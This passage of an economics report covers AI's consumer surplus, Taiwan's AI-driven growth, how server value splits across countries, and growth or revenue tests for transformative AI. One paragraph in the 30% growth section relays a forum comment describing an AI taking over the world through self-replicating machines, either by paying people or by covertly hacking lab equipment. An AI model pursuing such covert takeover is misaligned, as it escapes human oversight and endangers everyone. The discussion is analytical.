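A small group of users accounts for most of the surplus. Half of the $98 average comes from the range between $150 and $400, but the survey made no offers between those amounts to show how many people would have accepted them. If everyone who refused $150 but would take $400 had a price just over $150, the average would be $79 and the total $78 billion. If they had all held out for almost $400, the average would be $117 and the total $116 billion. But 44% of users would have given up AI for a month for $1. If all 115 million users in March 2026 had valued AI at the median of $11.40, the surplus would have been only $16 billion.

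The answers at $55 and $150 are also suspiciously close, since almost tripling the payment persuaded hardly anyone else to give up AI. Casual users and people who depend on AI may really be that sharply divided, but some respondents may also have refused without thinking much about the amount, because the payment was imaginary and they lost nothing by asking for more. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so this method gives higher values than asking what they would pay.

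The blogger stevenc81, in *What AI is actually worth*, argues that the estimates are five to ten times too high, given what people do when AI costs real money. That would reduce the $172 billion to between $17 billion and $34 billion. However, people's reluctance to pay when they can use a free version is weak evidence of what they would lose if every version disappeared. Other errors lower the estimates. About 12% of users refused even $400, and the calculation leaves out anything they would have demanded above that. A month without AI may also be easier to put up with than a year, because people can postpone some tasks they would use it for.

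The surplus is therefore probably in the tens or low hundreds of billions of dollars. The increase between the two surveys is more reliable than the level in either year, since many of the biases would affect both years in the same way.

### Why consumer surplus is not a share of GDP

*Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) divides the $97 billion by US GDP of $29.3 trillion in 2024 and gets 0.33%. This ratio isn't a true share, because GDP values products at the prices people pay and leaves out the surplus on all of them. Most people would pay far more than they do now for water, electricity and antibiotics rather than go without. Including the surplus on AI but not on other products would make AI look far too large, and including the surplus on every product would produce a total much bigger than GDP.

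Surplus can also turn into GDP without anyone producing more. Suppose ten million people use a free chatbot that each values at $30 a month. Their surplus is $300 million a month, and their use adds nothing to consumer spending. If the company starts charging $20 a month and everyone stays, consumer spending rises by $200 million a month and the surplus falls to $100 million, though the service hasn't changed. Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP would count the chatbot either way, but at the cost of the computing it uses, which may be far from $30.

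The surplus also cannot be added to the $550 billion of potential output, because that could count the same benefit twice. Many people use the same chatbot at home and at work, and someone who refuses to give it up for $150 may value it mainly for the hours it saves at work. If those hours produce something that an employer sells, GDP already includes it.

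## Taiwan and the spread of AI's value added across countries

By a rough estimate, AI demand accounted for 10–15% of Taiwan's GDP in 2026, compared with about 1% of the world's. Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's AI chips, and to Foxconn, the world's largest assembler of servers. The estimate covers what Taiwan earns by making equipment for AI, not what Taiwanese businesses produce with AI, which could be much smaller.

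### Taiwan's growth in 2025 and 2026

Taiwan's economy grew 8.76% in 2025, and in November 2026 the government's statistics office forecast growth of 13.28% for 2026, which would be the fastest since 1978 (Chan 2026, *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate*). Both rates cover a full year, so they are not inflated by annualizing a single quarter.

Taiwan's statistics office forecast in November 2025 that GDP would grow 3.54% in 2026, then raised the figure to 7.71% in February, 9.64% in May and 11.05% in August. According to 聯合新聞網's *AI熱持續+台美關稅談判助攻 主計總處大幅上修今年GDP7.71%* (2026), the first forecast was cautious because the United States had threatened a 100% tariff on semiconductors. A trade agreement in January removed much of that risk, but the later increases came mostly from stronger AI demand.

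Servers and related products were less than 10% of Taiwan's goods exports in 2023, nearly 20% in 2024 and nearly 30% in 2025. In May the statistics office expected them to reach nearly 40% in 2026, as 聯合新聞網's *AI需求爆發 主計總處估今年經濟成長衝9.64%寫16年新高* (2026) reported. Adding chips and other electronics gives a much higher share. UA.News' *DBS keeps Taiwan GDP growth forecast at 11.6% this year* cited the bank DBS's estimate that electronic components and information and communications products made up nearly 80% of exports in the first nine months of 2026. These categories include phones and ordinary computers, so they are too broad to measure AI.

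The statistics office also estimates how much net exports contributed to growth. The 2025 figures come from NOWnews' *15年來新高！主計總處：台灣2025年經濟成長率概估為8.63％* (2026), and predate small upward revisions to GDP:

| | GDP growth | Net exports | Domestic spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, first estimate | 8.63% | 6.63 points | 2.00 points |
| 2026, May forecast | 9.64% | 5.23 points | 4.41 points |

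Net exports supplied 77% of Taiwan's growth in 2025 but only 54% in the 2026 forecast. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI mattered less, because some of the growth that the accounts attribute to domestic spending also comes from AI. Taiwanese companies have been expanding their factories to meet AI orders, and importing machines for those factories raises investment and lowers net exports. RTTNews' *Taiwan GDP Growth Revised Higher In Q3* (2026) reported that investment, including inventories, was 26.74% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier.

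### AI's share of Taiwan's GDP

Taiwan's GDP is about $1.1 trillion in 2026. This is the official 2027 forecast of $50,779 per person multiplied by a population of about 23 million, less a year of growth. Goods exports are forecast at $938.6 billion (NOWnews, *近48年來新高！台灣全年經濟成長上看13.28％ 明年可達6.51%*, 2026), which is 85% of GDP.

If servers make up nearly 40% of those exports, Taiwan sells about $370 billion of them abroad, equal to a third of its GDP. But this is a ratio of sales to GDP, and most of a server's price pays for work done in other countries. Value added gives a much lower figure:

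| | Annual sales | Taiwanese value added | Share of Taiwan's GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips made by TSMC | $88 billion | 80%, or $70 billion | 6% |
| Servers, excluding those chips | $370 billion | 15%, or $56 billion | 5% |
| Total | | $126 billion | 11% |

Exponential View estimates that Nvidia and other chip designers paid TSMC $22 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the $88 billion is four times that. The 80% and 15% are assumptions. The first is much higher because TSMC buys fairly few materials relative to its sales, while server assemblers spend most of their revenue on parts. If the Taiwanese share of the rest of the server were 10%, the total would be just under 10% of GDP, and at 25% it would be about 15%.

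Another way to estimate AI's importance is to compare Taiwan's GDP with what it would have been under normal growth. If the official forecast is right, GDP will be about 23% higher in 2026 than in 2024. Growth of 3.5% a year, close to the statistics office's original forecast for 2026, would have raised it by 7% over the two years. The difference is 13% of 2026 GDP. With growth of 4.8% a year, Taiwan's recent five-year average, the difference is 11%.

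The two methods give similar answers but measure different things. The growth method leaves out AI work that Taiwan was already doing in 2024, but includes factory construction, consumer spending from higher incomes and anything else that raised growth. The value-added method leaves out those indirect effects, but its server figure includes some machines that don't run AI. The two methods support a range of 10–15%, but not a precise figure within it.

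This makes Taiwan unusually vulnerable if AI investment falls. If AI demand directly supplies 11% of GDP, a 25% drop in that output would lower GDP by almost 3% before any effect on consumers or other businesses. Export orders showed little sign of a drop in October, reaching almost $124 billion, 78.3% more than a year earlier, while US orders rose 96.3%. However, the economist Lu Cheng-tao said that buying could well change in the first half of 2027 (quoted in Wagner, 2026, *Taiwan erwartet durch KI-Boom stärkstes Wachstum seit fast 50 Jahren*).

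### One server and several countries' GDP

US companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most AI chips. TSMC manufactures many of them in Taiwan, and other companies supply the memory that goes into the same package. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to Soto and colleagues. Server makers then add processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. Carpinelli and colleagues note that assembly is the hardest stage to trace, because it involves thousands of cheaper parts and takes place in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

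Suppose a US cloud company pays $100 for a server assembled in Taiwan, and $70 of this pays for AI chips with their memory. In early 2026 the chip designers paid TSMC about 23% of what they received for their chips, which would be $16 here. The other amounts are assumptions chosen to show how the accounting works:

| Work | Country | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design and the designer's profit | United States | $46 |
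| Chip manufacturing | Taiwan | $16 |
| Memory in the chip package | South Korea | $8 |
| Assembly and Taiwanese parts | Taiwan | $15 |
| Other parts | Several countries | $15 |
| Total | | $100 |

Taiwan receives only $31 of the price of a $100 server it exports, and its value added is lower still because TSMC and the other suppliers buy some materials abroad. The United States imports the server but does the most valuable part of the work, which accounts for $46 of the price. US GDP should include that $46, though official statistics may miss some of it.

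A country's exports of AI servers are a poor guide to how much it earns from them, because where a server is assembled affects trade figures much more than GDP. Suppose assembly accounts for $5 of Taiwan's $15, and the company moves it to Mexico. Mexico then exports the $100 server, but its GDP rises by only $5. Taiwan's receipts fall from $31 to $26.

Part of the $16 for chip manufacturing also pays for machines that TSMC bought from the Dutch company ASML. Dutch GDP already included those machines when ASML made them.

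### South Korea

South Korea supplies much of the memory for AI, but its economy is growing far more slowly than Taiwan's. In October the IMF forecast 2026 growth of 3.3% for South Korea and 10.7% for Taiwan. Taiwan later raised its own forecast to 13.28%.

One reason is that much of South Korea's gain has come from higher prices. Its chip export volumes were 30.5% higher in September than a year earlier, while average prices in dollars were 182% higher. Together, these increases raised the value of its chip exports to nearly 3.7 times its earlier level (1.305 × 2.82). In Taiwan, by contrast, larger volumes accounted for about 80% of the increase in chip exports in the first quarter, according to a Bank of Korea report described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chip boom jump-starts Taiwan's consumer spending, but not Korea's*.

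Real growth therefore understates how much South Korea has gained from the memory shortage, because it leaves out the extra income from higher prices. But some of the 182% may come from customers switching to more advanced chips, which should count as real output.

The industry also employs a much smaller share of workers in South Korea than in Taiwan. In 2025, 390,000 South Koreans worked in making chips and other information technology, or 1.9% of the workforce, compared with 910,000 people, or 10.6%, in Taiwan. This probably helps explain why consumer spending rose only 2.1% in South Korea in the first three quarters of 2026, compared with 5.4% in Taiwan. But Taiwan's government gave each person about $310 between November 2025 and April 2026, and share prices rose strongly, so wages from the AI industry can't account for the whole difference.

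### The IMF's view of AI and world growth

In October, the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reported that the IMF expected AI investment to offset much of the damage from war in the Middle East and high energy prices. The IMF also expected imports to offset AI's boost to US growth.

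The benefits go to relatively few countries. Taiwan and South Korea account for 62% of net trade in AI computing equipment (UA.News' *IMF raises Taiwan GDP growth forecast to 10.7%*). The United States and China took more than 75% of net imports in 2025 (Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026)). IMF head Kristalina Georgieva estimated that the AI boom could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in Asia's advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in its emerging ones (APA's *IWF-Chefin* (2026)).

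AI looks much larger in trade statistics than in GDP. The IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, said that world trade grew 8.3% between 2023 and 2025 and would have grown only 4.6% without trade in AI products, which grew 29% (Cyprus Mail's *AI boom bolstered growth in global trade, benefiting China and India* (2026)). If AI products account for the 3.7-point difference, they made up about 13% of trade in 2023. Georgieva similarly said that AI hardware and related products were more than a tenth of world goods trade.

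But trade statistics count the full price of a product each time it crosses a border. South Korean memory might go to Taiwan, then to Mexico inside a chip package, and finally to the United States in a server. The memory's value appears in exports three times but in world GDP only once.

AI's share of world output is about 1%, counting Goldman Sachs' estimate of AI investment in 2026 (0.9%) and customers' spending on generative AI in June (0.14%). Taiwan produced about 0.8% of world GDP in 2025, so its growth of 13.28% adds only about 0.1 percentage points to world growth.

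The IMF's forecast assumes that AI demand will moderate, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The IMF also calculated what could happen if AI does better or worse than that:

| Scenario | Effect on GDP compared with the main forecast |
| --- | --- |
| More AI investment, with larger and earlier productivity gains | World 0.6% higher by 2029, China 0.7% higher |
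| Disappointing AI profits, with US shares falling 20% | World 1.1% lower by 2028, Asia 1.7% lower |

The favourable scenario comes from 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), and the unfavourable one from Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026). AI's actual effect could fall outside the range between them. The scenarios use different years and assumptions, so the fact that the loss is larger than the gain doesn't show that AI is more likely to harm growth than help it.

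### Making AI equipment and using AI

In the four-company economy, the chip maker and the law firm were in the same country. If they were in different countries, the chip maker's country would export $100 of chips and the law firm's country would use AI to produce legal services. A high AI share of GDP in the chip maker's country would come from selling chips to foreign companies, even if nobody in that country used AI at work. The law firm's country might produce much more because of AI, but its statistics would record that output under legal services.

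Taiwan resembles the first country, although its businesses use AI too. The Bank of Korea report found that output of information technology manufacturers in Taiwan rose 82.3% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2026, compared with only 5.5% for other manufacturers. This is weak evidence about AI use, because tariffs or poor demand could have held back other industries, and AI might have helped them avoid a decline. But most of Taiwan's manufacturing boom clearly came from making technology rather than a general rise in productivity.

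The distinction also matters for the United States. Soto and colleagues found that productivity had grown faster in industries more exposed to AI, but that the trends in high-, medium- and low-exposure industries had changed little over time. They concluded in July that the evidence fitted a period of building AI infrastructure better than one of widespread job displacement. The IMF said in October that it was not yet clear whether AI demand would lead to faster productivity growth.

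Sometimes a third country runs the equipment. Taiwan sends 18% of its AI servers to Southeast Asia, and NOWnews reported that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese companies' use of data centres there. If a Chinese company rents a Taiwanese-built server in Malaysia, Taiwan earns money by making the server, Malaysia by running it, and China by selling what the company produces with it. Malaysia could have a large AI industry by value added while most of the extra output from using AI is counted in China's GDP.

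## Growth and revenue thresholds proposed as tests of transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People have proposed several numerical tests for it, or for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most human work. The tests include world economic growth of 30% a year, growth of 10% a year, and $100 billion of profit for OpenAI. AI had met none of them by late 2026. That is only weak evidence about what AI can do, because growth and profit may come years after the capability that causes them. An economy can also grow by more than 10% without transformative AI. Taiwan's is forecast to grow by more than 13% in 2026, mostly from making AI equipment.

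### Karnofsky's definition

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving, which planned to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. He wanted a term for AI with the largest possible impact, whether or not it resembled a human mind.

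He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of these ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then causes such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- It is itself the main cause of the transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

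The only economic threshold in Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI is the ability to do work that accounts for half of world wages, whether or not anyone pays AI to do it. A model could meet this threshold on the day its training ended, before it had added anything to GDP. Karnofsky called the definition "far from precise" and expected people to use their own judgement.

The shorter definition is even harder to measure. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. Open Philanthropy itself later wrote that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because of all the talk of AI starting a "4th industrial revolution".

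A growth rate doesn't settle whether AI is transformative, because growth was slow even during the Industrial Revolution. According to figures in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), British GDP per person rose by a factor of only 1.7 between 1760 and 1840, or about 0.7% a year, which is slow by today's standards. AI could therefore cause an equally important transition without making the economy grow any faster than it does now.

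### World growth of 30% a year

Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives world economic growth to about 20–30% a year, and she thought it about 80% likely this century. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, her colleague Davidson (2021) examined whether economics gave a strong reason to reject a probability that high. He called growth above 30% a year "explosive" and studied whether it could happen by 2100. At 30% growth, the world economy would double about every two and a half years, compared with every 23 years at 3%.

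A tenfold rise in growth has happened before, though over much longer periods. World growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. If AI could replace researchers and other workers, more output would pay for more AI, which would produce more ideas, and growth could accelerate again.

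Davidson thought explosive growth was plausible but far from certain, and that long-run stagnation was plausible too. Every expert in the survey he cited thought it 90% likely that growth in GDP per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, but the survey didn't mention advanced AI. He also considered the objection that no part of the economy was growing explosively, which is weaker now because sales of generative AI have been growing far faster than 30% a year.

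The IMF forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026, about a tenth of Davidson's 30% threshold. Customers' spending on generative AI was about 0.14% of world GDP in June 2026, so the industry would have to become almost 200 times larger in a single year to add the other 27 percentage points through its own sales. If it tripled every year, it would add 27 points only once it made up 13.5% of the world economy (13.5% × 200%). Productivity gains among AI users could raise growth sooner, but the test would still give very little warning.

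A false alarm is less likely, since the world economy has never grown by 30% in a year. The most likely cause of a false alarm would be a price index that adjusted for AI quality as strongly as Korinek and McKelvey's does.

Growth is also a poor measure of harm that doesn't pass through markets. A comment on the LessWrong forum, under *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, describes two ways an AI could take over the world with tiny self-replicating machines. It could earn a large part of world GDP and pay people to build them, or it could quietly hack laboratory equipment to make them. The outcome is the same, but only the first would show up in GDP beforehand. Such machines don't exist yet, but the point applies equally to the surveillance and weapons in Karnofsky's definition, which could transform a society while adding little to its output.

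### Nadella's 10% benchmark

In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a lower threshold of 10% world economic growth. He called this the real benchmark and dismissed AI companies' announcements that they had reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He expected the ordinary businesses that use AI to benefit most from it, so the gains should appear in GDP.

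Satya Nadella's 10% growth benchmark is less exact than it sounds. In the answer where he gave that figure, he also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for the developed world. Later in 2025, he applied the 10% to the developed world, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has a formula to gauge the long-term success* (2025).

The distance to the benchmark depends on whether growth is nominal or real. Real US GDP rose about 2.4% over the year to September 2026, less than half the 5% version of the benchmark. But in current dollars, the IMF's April figures imply that the world economy will grow by almost 7% in 2026, about three points short of 10%. Some of that growth comes from inflation and changes in exchange rates, so real growth is the sensible measure.

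Nadella said that 10% annual growth may have been the peak of the Industrial Revolution. The figures that Wachter and Wachter collected suggest postwar East Asia is a better comparison. Japan's GDP per person rose tenfold between 1945 and 1970, or 9.6% a year, partly because Japan was rebuilding after a war and adopting technology that richer countries already had. A country can grow by about 10% a year without AI, but such growth would be much more surprising across the developed world as a whole, which has no richer countries to catch up with.

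Building data centres could also produce a false positive. Suppose the US economy is growing at 2%, and investment in data centres jumps from 2% of GDP to 10% in one year. If US companies make all the equipment, the extra investment adds eight percentage points to growth, bringing it to 10%, even if the data centres have no customers yet. Nadella anticipated this when he said that growth "can't just be supply-side", but a GDP growth rate doesn't show whether the growth comes from building AI or from using it. One would also have to check whether the businesses that use AI were producing more.

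Patel pointed out that 10% growth would mean an extra $10 trillion of output a year, and asked why Microsoft was investing $80 billion instead of $800 billion. Nadella replied that supply and demand eventually have to match, and that he checked whether they did by watching revenue from running models for customers. Five companies, including Microsoft, now expect to invest a combined $755 billion or so in 2026, and world growth has not sped up.

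The benchmark would also miss a slower transformation. If AI raised growth from 2% to 4% for 50 years, people would end up about 2.6 times as rich as they would have been without it. That is a bigger gain than Britain made between 1760 and 1840, but growth would stay far below 10%.

### The $100 billion profit clause

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in return for commercial rights to its technology. Those rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed to define AGI in their contract. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves a lot of room for argument with billions of dollars at stake.

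Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on an undisclosed agreement from the previous year. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The clause refers to total profits, not profits in one year, though people often describe it as AGI meaning a profit of $100 billion. Because the condition was the ability to generate those profits, OpenAI could have argued that it had met the condition before it had the money.

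OpenAI is far from $100 billion in profit. In 2025 it spent about $21 billion more than it took in, and The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reported that the company didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. If it then made $10 billion in profit a year, it would take ten years to reach $100 billion.

Profit is also a poor test of capability. A good chatbot with enough subscribers could earn $100 billion over a decade without being able to replace many workers. If several companies developed AGI at about the same time, they might compete until prices barely covered their costs. Their customers would then receive most of the benefit, and the companies might never earn $100 billion. The clause made more sense as a way for the two companies to decide when the early investors had received enough.

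The agreement has changed twice since then. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies hadn't said who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. OpenAI didn't say so directly, but with these dates fixed, a declaration of AGI would have little effect on the agreement.

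### Tripling from $200 billion to the size of the world economy

In August 2026, You and Bye calculated how long generative AI's revenue could keep growing at its recent pace. They started from a market of nearly $200 billion a year that triples annually, or grows roughly tenfold every two years. The shares below use world GDP of $128 trillion:

| Years from August 2026 | AI revenue per year | Share of 2026 world GDP |
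| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0.2 trillion | 0.16% |
| 1 | $0.6 trillion | 0.5% |
| 2 | $1.8 trillion | 1.4% |
| 3 | $5.4 trillion | 4.2% |
| 4 | $16.2 trillion | 13% |
| 5 | $48.6 trillion | 38% |
| 6 | $145.8 trillion | 114% |

The exact time is ln(128 ÷ 0.2) ÷ ln 3, or about 5.9 years. If the rest of the world economy grew by 6% a year in current dollars, the time would be about four months longer.

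You and Bye call the calculation very naive and "not really a reasonable forecast". They use it to show that within about six years, either AI revenue growth has to slow or AI has to reshape the whole economy. The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate than to the starting point. If revenue doubled every year instead of tripling, it would take more than nine years to reach the same level. If growth slowed as it usually does, with revenue tripling in the first year and then growing by 150%, 100%, 50%, 30% and 20%, it would reach about $7 trillion after six years, which would still make AI one of the largest industries in the world.

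Both recent surges followed a particular advance, which is one reason to expect slower growth. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT appeared, then only tripled in 2024. The surge in 2026 came from coding agents, which You and Bye think became much more useful with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. Rapid growth may therefore depend on further advances of that size, such as AI that can handle large projects or most office work.

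OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown more slowly since August, by about 25% in roughly three months, a pace that would multiply it by 2.4 in a year. Tripling in a year requires growth of almost 32% a quarter. At the slower pace, the industry's revenue would take 7.3 years to match the size of the world economy, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

Past companies have also been a poor guide to AI revenue growth. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had grown from around $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue as quickly as OpenAI planned to do by 2028. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion to $81 billion in the first ten months of 2026, although its revenue for the full year will be much lower than $81 billion.

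AI companies could earn tens of trillions of dollars a year only if AI did a large share of the world's work, so the revenue extrapolation isn't independent evidence that transformative AI is coming. Someone who doubts that AI will be able to do that much work should also doubt that revenue will keep tripling.

### AI Futures Project's revenue model

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, made a similar extrapolation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It started from revenue of $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year, which reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the group uses revenue to predict a much earlier event, the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

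The model links the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so

future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15).

The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it develops an Automated Coder. Suppose they guess $1 trillion a year and the company now earns $80 billion. Its revenue would have to grow 12.5-fold, which corresponds to a rise of about 16.5 points in the index. The index is rising by about 15 points a year, so this would take 1.1 years. But the forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, with central estimates of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, it would take 1.4 years.

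If the right threshold were $10 trillion, sixfold growth would reach it only about 1.3 years later. Rapid growth makes the forecast date fairly insensitive to the choice of revenue threshold, but it also means a sharp slowdown would make the forecast wrong.

Using the index instead of a trend over time lets the model account for changes in the pace of AI progress. If a slowdown in data centre construction delays better models, revenue grows more slowly. If AI speeds up AI research, the index and revenue both rise faster. But the formula leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as higher profit margins or a decision to use more computing for customers and less for training. The forecasters acknowledge these omissions and that revenue may not keep rising exponentially with capability.

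The forecasters give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, but also use the length of tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less impressive because the same people chose the assumptions for each method, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. A separate comparison with their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, suggested mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. Their forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible and that governments don't intervene to slow it down.

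### The productivity boom implied by capital spending

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, infer companies' expectations from investment rather than revenue. They reason that companies buy equipment only if they expect it to earn enough to cover its wear and the return that investors require. If companies suddenly want far more equipment, they must believe each unit has become more productive.

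In their model, the amount of equipment an AI company wants is proportional to its productivity, so wanting 2.7 times as much equipment implies that productivity has risen 2.7-fold. They calculate the increase from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

1. The companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year and they were only replacing it, they had equipment worth $620 billion.
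2. They will invest about $2,452 billion in 2024–2027, including a forecast of $755 billion for 2026 and an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027.
3. If their equipment grew 2.69-fold, to about $1,670 billion, they would spend about $1,200 billion on expansion and replacement in the first year, and $1,250 billion on replacement over the next three. This matches the total.

Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure themselves, because none of the companies has given formal guidance for that year. If spending stayed at $755 billion in 2027, the implied boom would be 2.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold, so the result doesn't depend heavily on that estimate.

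To look further ahead, they assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The investment figures support only the 5%, not the larger numbers, because Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent the greatest uncertainty about whether a boom will happen. They add these gains to about 19% of ordinary growth over seven years. Even in the "singularity" scenario, growth would then average about 8.5% a year, below Nadella's benchmark and far below Davidson's, although individual years could be higher.

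Share prices give an estimate of what investors expect after 2030. In May 2026, large US companies' dividends were about 1% of their share prices. If investors require a return of 8% after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. In the model, a 4% annual chance of another boom would produce that growth. This estimate attributes the expected growth of the entire stock market to AI. It also depends on the return investors require, and at 6% the chance of a boom falls to about 3%.

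The main assumption is that the companies together are not destroying value. Investment reflects what managers believe, and they can be wrong, as telecom managers were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Managers may also overinvest because each hopes to win most of the market. Wachter and Wachter tested for this by repeating the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor, and the implied boom ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Competition for the same customers therefore doesn't account for the result, but shared overoptimism still could.

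The model's "AI sector" is also much broader than generative AI, because it includes everything the five companies invested in during 2022, such as Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this sector produced about $870 billion a year before the boom and will produce $2.3 trillion a year after 2027, far more than customers spend on generative AI. The sector already made up about 3% of output before the boom, so the 8% share in the moderate scenario is not a forecast that AI will grow from its current level of less than 1% of GDP to 8%.

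## Does low AI revenue show that AI cannot yet replace workers?

OpenAI and Anthropic together earn less than 1% of what the world's knowledge workers earn, meaning people whose jobs consist mostly of handling information. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the labs would earn far more if their models could do those jobs. He is probably right that the models can't yet replace most knowledge workers, but the revenue gap is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests, because by Patel's own rough estimate the labs have only enough computing capacity to replace a few million people, however good their models are.

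### Patel's argument

Patel set out the argument in December 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.
2. If AI could do their work as well as they do, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on it.
3. AI labs earn a tiny fraction of that.
4. So the models are nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers.

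The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Knowledge workers' pay and the labs' revenue are easy enough to estimate, so the argument depends on whether companies would spend trillions.

Patel thinks the ability AI lacks is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this was a standard problem and that it would be easy to train a model to do it. Patel replies that each lab prepares its slides differently, and that a typical job involves a hundred small tasks like this, which change from day to day. Training a model for each one would cost more than it saved, whereas a person picks them up from a few corrections.

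His conclusion is about whole jobs. He defines AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and expects it within a decade or two. A model that did half of everyone's work would be extremely useful but would not meet that definition.

### The wage comparison in late 2026

Patel exaggerated in saying that lab revenue was four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, too low. The two labs' run rate was about $30 billion at the end of 2025, and 10,000 times that is $300 trillion, more than twice world output. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, the gap was a factor of 1,000.

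There is no standard figure for what knowledge workers earn in total, but labour's share of all income gives an upper limit. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an episode of Patel's podcast with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, puts that share at about 60%, which implies labour income of $77 trillion for the world and $20 trillion for the United States. Patel has also mentioned a lower world figure of more than $50 trillion, without giving a source.

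| | Annual pay | Labs' run rate | Run rate ÷ pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All workers, world (60% of GDP) | $77 trillion | $131 billion | 0.17% |
| All workers, world (Patel's figure) | $50 trillion | $131 billion | 0.26% |
| Knowledge workers, world (example) | $30 trillion | $131 billion | 0.44% |
| All workers, United States (60% of GDP) | $20 trillion | $87 billion | 0.44% |

The last row counts only the labs' estimated revenue from US customers. In the example with $30 trillion of pay, the gap has narrowed from a factor of 1,000 to about 230 in a year. It is still too large for any plausible correction to the wage figures to close.

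Patel still held this view in August 2026, when he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that models were far from automating the whole job of a white-collar worker. But revenue has grown faster than he seems to have expected. In his 2025 essay, he predicted that by 2030 the labs would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work. His guest on the August episode, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis (no relation), expected them to earn that much in 2027.

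If that happens and knowledge workers keep their jobs, Dwarkesh Patel will have been right that AI can earn a lot without being AGI. Revenue would have grown many times over without the ability he considers essential, so the size of the gap would be a poor guide to how far away that ability is.

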